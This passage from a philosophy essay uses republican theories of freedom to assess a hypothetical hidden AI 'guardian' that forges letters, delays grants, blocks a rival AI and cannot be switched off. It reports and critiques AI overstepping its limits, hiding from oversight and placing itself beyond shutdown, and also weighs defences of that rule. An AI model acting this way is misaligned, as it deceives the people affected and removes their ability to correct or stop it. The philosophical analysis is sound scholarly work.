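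Holding the vote before any AI could tamper with it would reduce this risk, although voters could never be certain that they were early enough. Their consent could still be valid, just as a patient's signature on a hospital form is valid if nobody has tampered with the form, even if she can't prove that nobody has.

The guardian that has already stopped two pandemics might secretly encourage such a vote and then rely on the result. But the voters would believe they were deciding whether to start the scheme, not whether to continue it, and many would vote differently if they knew it was already running. To ask them honestly, the guardian would have to reveal itself first. It might argue instead that people would have approved such a scheme if somebody had proposed it in time, but that argument relies on hypothetical consent again. Even an honest vote would authorize only what the guardian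 did afterwards, so the scientists who received its forged letters before the vote would still be entitled to complain about them.

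## Whether a kind ruler who cannot be challenged still dominates

No human can switch off the guardian that stopped the two pandemics. If elected proxies could, it would be more like a servant than a ruler. Even if it always uses its power kindly and its subjects live well, some political philosophers would still say that its subjects aren't free, because they have a master. These philosophers call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic and not any modern party. They object to domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere with you and that you don't control, whether or not it ever does interfere.

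### The slave of a kindly master

The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit revived this way of thinking about freedom. Both argue, in Dahl and Nexø's summary, that a husband can dominate his wife, a master his slave and a king his subjects without actually interfering with them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard example of a master who may legally whip his slaves whenever he likes, but is good-natured and mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is just the absence of interference, these slaves are fairly free, and one of them could become freer by learning his master's moods and how to please him. Republicans find this absurd, because the master's power is as great as before and the slave has only got better at living with it. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

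Joseph Priestley made a similar point about the American colonies in 1769, when Britain still governed them fairly lightly. He argued that if the British could make the colonists pay one penny, they could use the same power to take their last penny. Likewise, the power that let the guardian delay a few grants to stop a pandemic would also let it delay any grant for any reason.

Unlike a slave, the guardian's subjects don't know that they have a master. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, argues that this makes no difference to whether they are free. Someone who later learns that another person had such power over her will realize that she was less free than she thought. The dominating party does have to know about its power, since it couldn't use it otherwise, but the guardian does know. In one way its subjects are worse off than a slave, who can at least try to keep his master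 in a good mood.

### Interference that nobody controls

Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett give a more exact definition in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019): a person is free to do something or not to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in her choice.

You can interfere in someone's choice by removing an option, penalizing her for choosing it, or deceiving her about it. A credible threat to do any of these also counts. The guardian therefore interferes when it delays a grant or forges a letter. It already uses its power over people, unlike a kindly master who leaves his slaves alone, and republicans would object to that power even if the guardian stopped using it.

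An ability to interfere is uncontrolled if its owner can use it more or less at will, however unlikely he is to do so. Isaiah Berlin, who defended the view that freedom is non-interference, compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, replies that open doors aren't enough if a doorkeeper can shut them whenever he likes. The guardian is a doorkeeper nobody can see, so people who find a door shut don't realize that anyone shut it.

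Republicans don't object equally to every power of this kind. Pettit is mainly concerned with the basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in a particular society, such as communicating, associating with other people and managing your own affairs. A power to impose trivial penalties may be harmless, but the guardian can rewrite what people say to each other and damage their careers, so it has power over choices that Pettit thinks a society must protect.

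### Serving people's interests and answering to them

Courts and tax offices interfere with people constantly. Republicans don't oppose all government, so they need a way to tell when such interference amounts to domination. In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit said that interference is arbitrary unless something forces it to track the interests and ideas of the people it affects. In later work he asks whether those people control the interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the later version as a clearer statement of the same view, but the two versions seem to give different results for the guardian.

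The guardian might pass a test that only required it to track people's interests, since it saved them from two pandemics and may understand what is good for them better than they do. But Pettit's early test also requires something to force the guardian to track those interests. If it does so only because it cares about its subjects, it is like the kindly master. The subjects' own ideas matter too, and many of them surely think that receiving genuine letters is in their interests.

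Dropping the word "forces" and calling power acceptable whenever it serves people well would make freedom the same as being well governed, so a slave would become free if his master managed his life skilfully enough.

The later test is much harder for the guardian to pass. In the encyclopedia's version of one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses to return it without that notice, he interferes with her choice but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, explains that on Pettit's view Bob would dominate her if he withheld the key out of his own concern for her health.

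Citizens disagree about what the state should do, so they can't each give it instructions in this way. Pettit instead wants them to share control of it equally. His 2026 paper describes three kinds of power a state might use to dominate people, and how citizens can limit each.

| Power | How citizens can limit it | The guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping people under its rule | A constitutional right to leave | It rules the whole planet |
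| Singling people out | General laws and independent courts | It chooses whose letters to alter |
| Choosing which rules to impose | Elections, protests and legal challenges | It makes its own rules |

Pettit doesn't blame any state for the fact that everyone has to live under some state, since nobody set up the world that way. The guardian can't use this excuse, because it deliberately made its rule worldwide and blocked a rival.

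Pettit also has a test for whether citizens share control of the state well enough. If the government builds a prison near your home, you should have good reason to think that this was just tough luck, and not a result of officials' hostility or indifference to you. The test depends on how decisions are really made, not on what the losers believe. Pettit says that a state can pass even if some losers wrongly suspect hostility. By the same reasoning, the guardian can fail even though its subjects suspect nothing and the researcher whose grant it delayed probably thinks she had bad luck.

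### Why predicting people's wishes gives them no control

The cupboard example also shows why hypothetical consent doesn't help. Suppose Andrea never gave Bob the key, but he took it after correctly predicting that she would have asked him to look after it. If she changes her mind, she will get it back only if he decides to respect her wishes. This is close to Enoch's point about sovereignty, that knowing what someone would decide doesn't give them the last say.

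If the guardian promised to stand down once it predicted that people would refuse consent, their wishes would have some effect, but only as long as it kept its promise. Lovett and Pettit say that a person needs protection that would survive changes both in her own preferences and in those of whoever has power over her. A master might work out each morning what his slave would like to do that day and then order him to do it. The slave's day would vary with his own wishes, but it would also change if the master no longer wanted to continue the arrangement.

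### A guardian that cannot turn cruel

The guardian's defenders could answer that its preferences can't change. A kind master might become cruel, but the guardian's builders may have made it incapable of acting against human interests. If domination requires the power to interfere at will, such a guardian might lack the power to dominate anyone.

Republicans usually hold that a ruler's inner restraint doesn't end domination, and Lovett and Pettit agree with their critics that virtuous self-restraint doesn't end it. However, Simpson notes that Pettit has allowed one exception, for an inner obstacle that disables a person as a phobia does. A burglar who is too terrified of heights to climb a ladder can't get in through your bedroom window, however much he wants to, and it doesn't matter that the obstacle is in his own mind.

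A constraint inside an AI could count if it took away an ability rather than just giving the AI a good character. Rost considers how a superintelligence might come to accept correction from humans. It might value doing so, or it might conclude that keeping people's trust is useful. In both cases it would be restraining itself, as a good master does. It might also be too weak to escape its constraints, but then it would hardly be a superintelligence. The remaining possibility is a design that makes escape impossible however intelligent the system is. Only this would work like the burglar's phobia while leaving the guardian its superior intelligence, and Rost says that nobody has yet demonstrated it for a system that capable.

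Even if a guardian could never act against human interests, it would still dominate people. It could decide whose grant to delay and whose letters to rewrite, as long as this benefited people overall. Similarly, if a drug made a slave owner incapable of cruelty, he would still decide where his slaves lived and worked. To end the guardian's domination, its builders would have to remove particular abilities, such as the ability to write in someone else's name.

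It also matters who can change the constraint. If the guardian can, it is only restraining itself. If its builders can, they have power over everyone through it.

A system would dominate people no more than a smoke alarm does, though, if it could only block orders for the ingredients of a few known biological weapons and nobody could alter it. It might not matter even if people hadn't noticed it. Pettit compares good laws to antibodies, which protect people just by being there. This is a real concession to the guardian, because people can then benefit from a safeguard they know nothing about without being any less free. But such a simple system couldn't have found the two plots, altered the messages or beaten a rival AI. The guardian could do these things because it had the wide discretion that republicans object to.

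### Protection from worse masters

The guardian may also protect people from domination by others. The rival AI that it blocked might have been a tyrant, and the guardian could stop a government or a company from enslaving people. Republicans should take this seriously, since they worry about domination by bosses and husbands as well as by kings. Lovett and Pettit say that societies should be designed to give people as much freedom from domination as can be expected. If the only alternative to the guardian were a cruel AI with the same powers, republicans would have good reason to choose the guardian.

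They give the state a similar job. It protects people from one another, which makes it powerful enough to dominate them itself, so Pettit asks who will guard people against their guardian. He answers that the people must control the state together, because otherwise it dominates them even while protecting them from one another.

The guardian's subjects bear this burden, and they may not get much protection from their old masters in return. An employer can still bully his staff unless the guardian decides to step in. If it does, they are safe from him only as long as it takes an interest in them.

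Freedom from domination isn't the only thing worth having. Parents have a lot of unchecked power over their children, and few people would abolish families for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we should ask whether family life would be worse if parents had less of this power and nothing else changed. Laws on children's rights did reduce it, and most people consider them an improvement. We can ask the same question about the guardian. It is hard to see why people would be less safe from pandemics if an outsider could stop the guardian from forging letters to innocent scientists. The lives it saves may well matter more than the domination, but most of the domination doesn't seem necessary for saving them.

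### Whether everybody dominates everybody

Some critics think republicans set the standard for freedom impossibly high. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, none of whom can interfere with him alone, though any two can together. If one master is hostile and the other two are kind, the slave plainly depends on the kind ones not to change sides. Simpson argues that he is just as dependent if all three are kind, since his safety still rests on their goodwill.

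His real-life example is a Dalit, a member of India's lowest social group, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. He is strong enough to fight off one attacker but not several. Even if everyone else in the village sincerely gave up the caste system, they could still change their minds and attack him together, and only their consciences would prevent it. If inner restraint doesn't count, they dominate him. But anyone who lives among other people faces a possible coalition like this, so nobody could ever be free in the republican sense.

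Simpson adds that republicans can't answer this objection by saying that a merely possible coalition has no real power, because they rely on the people's power to unite against a bad government. If the people have that power, he argues, they also have the power to unite against any individual.

Lovett and Pettit reply with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her, and two of them would like to. They can't attack her together unless each knows that the other wants to and both know of a plan, such as where and when to meet. Until then they might become a threat, but they don't yet have power over her. But if a café is full of racists who all know that the others would help to throw out a black customer, they dominate him even if they let him stay.

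Pettit has since added that citizens can be organized to do one thing together without being able to do another. Drivers cooperate to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they can't cooperate to attack cyclists, because they have no shared plan for that. This is a good answer for most large groups, but it is less convincing for Simpson's three masters, who could quickly agree on a plan.

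If Simpson is right, the guardian's defenders could say that depending on its goodwill is nothing new, since everyone already depends on the goodwill of others. Simpson concludes that freedom requires civic virtue, and the guardian may have plenty of it. But villagers depend on one another and have to live together, while the guardian doesn't depend on its subjects in this way and doesn't need anyone's help. Simpson discusses a test of power suggested by Niko Kolodny, another critic of republicanism. On this test, one agent has power over another if it would succeed in interfering once it decided to, with everyone else's intentions held fixed. A lone villager would fail against the man at the well. The guardian would succeed against almost anyone, so it counts as dominating people even on a definition that excludes possible coalitions.

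The jogger example also shows how much people lose when the guardian hides. To resist a ruler together, people have to want to resist, know that others want to, and have some idea of how to begin. When a government abuses its power, its people may meet all three conditions within days. Nobody can want to resist a ruler they have never heard of, so by hiding, the guardian prevents collective resistance, the one force that republicans rely on to control rulers.

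### Inferiority to something nobody sees

Kolodny thinks republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with having a master. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks people have a claim against being placed below another person in a social hierarchy, which he calls subordination. Subordination can come from having less status as well as from being in someone's power. It also has to show in how people act or feel, as when the stronger person exploits his position, or the weaker one fears him or is grateful for his restraint.

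On Kolodny's view, the hidden guardian doesn't seem to subordinate anyone. He holds that people can be subordinate only to other individual human beings, and only in genuine relationships with them. The guardian isn't human, and its subjects have no relationship with it that they know of. They don't fear it, flatter it or thank it. The hidden guardian might even be better on this view than Tegmark's Benevolent Dictator, whose subjects always know that it rules them. Telling people about the guardian could create an inferiority they had never felt, which would give it a respectable reason to hide.

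How well this defence works depends on why the superior has to be human. Kolodny argues that people can't be subordinate to a state, because it makes no sense to rank a person below a collective body. A single AI with a mind of its own isn't a collective body, so this reason may not apply to it. He also points out that citizens can be subordinate to the people who wear the state's robes and badges. If the guardian serves its programmers' values, its subjects may be subordinate to the programmers without knowing it.

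Even if nobody is subordinate to the guardian, people may still have grounds for complaint. Pettit gives the example of Nora and Torvald in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give Torvald power over his wife. If subordination were the whole problem, Torvald could solve it without any change in the law, by regretting this power and treating Nora with complete goodwill. But she would still be able to live as she liked only because he let her. According to Pettit, Kolodny himself accepts that being under an alien power may be objectionable, though he thinks being someone's inferior is worse.

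People who learned about the guardian would probably also feel that it had looked down on them. It had decided that they couldn't be trusted to know who ruled them, and it had assumed that knowing better entitled it to rule, which is Estlund's expert/boss fallacy. They might reasonably say that they had been its inferiors for years without knowing it.

Someone who rejects the republican idea of freedom can still object to the secrecy. Lazar uses a more ordinary idea of freedom, that people are free if they are protected from wrongful interference and the risk of it, but still requires a ruler's authorization to be public.

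### What would remove the objection

Republican theorists disagree about what it takes to control a ruler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett thinks effective rules, procedures or goals can be enough if everyone concerned knows about them. Pettit thinks the people themselves have to share control. Both allow officials some discretion, and neither requires a ruler to publish every decision in advance. The guardian could therefore keep its methods and targets secret, but people would have to know that it might exist and what it was allowed to do.

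Lovett and Pettit mention a view that others can protect a person by taking her side against the ruler, which seems to leave room for deeper secrecy. On this view, a dozen informed reviewers with the power to stop the guardian might be enough. But the reviewers would help decide how it used its power over everyone else, and nobody could question them or vote them out.

The five-year ballot, with its published limits and elected proxies, comes much closer to what republicans want, though the proxies' off switch would have to work. Rost warns that a formal right to override a superintelligence is useless if people can't exercise it. When officials dominate people, republicans can change the institutions or replace the officials, but neither remedy removes the difference in ability between people and a superintelligence. He suggests having several AI systems check one another, or finding constraints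 that hold however capable a system becomes. If neither is possible, even an openly elected guardian might still dominate people, and keeping the guardian secret would make the domination harder to notice.

The ballot also gives individuals no way to challenge what the guardian does to them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people governed by AI need accessible ways to challenge its decisions, impartial review and an effective remedy. He uses "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief that a power is rightful, and he warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis if people didn't believe its power was rightful. The hidden guardian avoids such a crisis only because people have no beliefs about it.

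A panel chosen by the proxies could provide this kind of review without giving away the guardian's methods. Anyone with an unexplained delay or a suspicious letter could complain to it. The panel would check the guardian's records, order the guardian to stop if it had broken the rules, and make sure that the person got her grant or an apology. If the panel found no wrongdoing, it could reject the complaint without revealing whether the guardian had been involved. But a researcher would complain to such a panel only if she knew that a guardian might exist.
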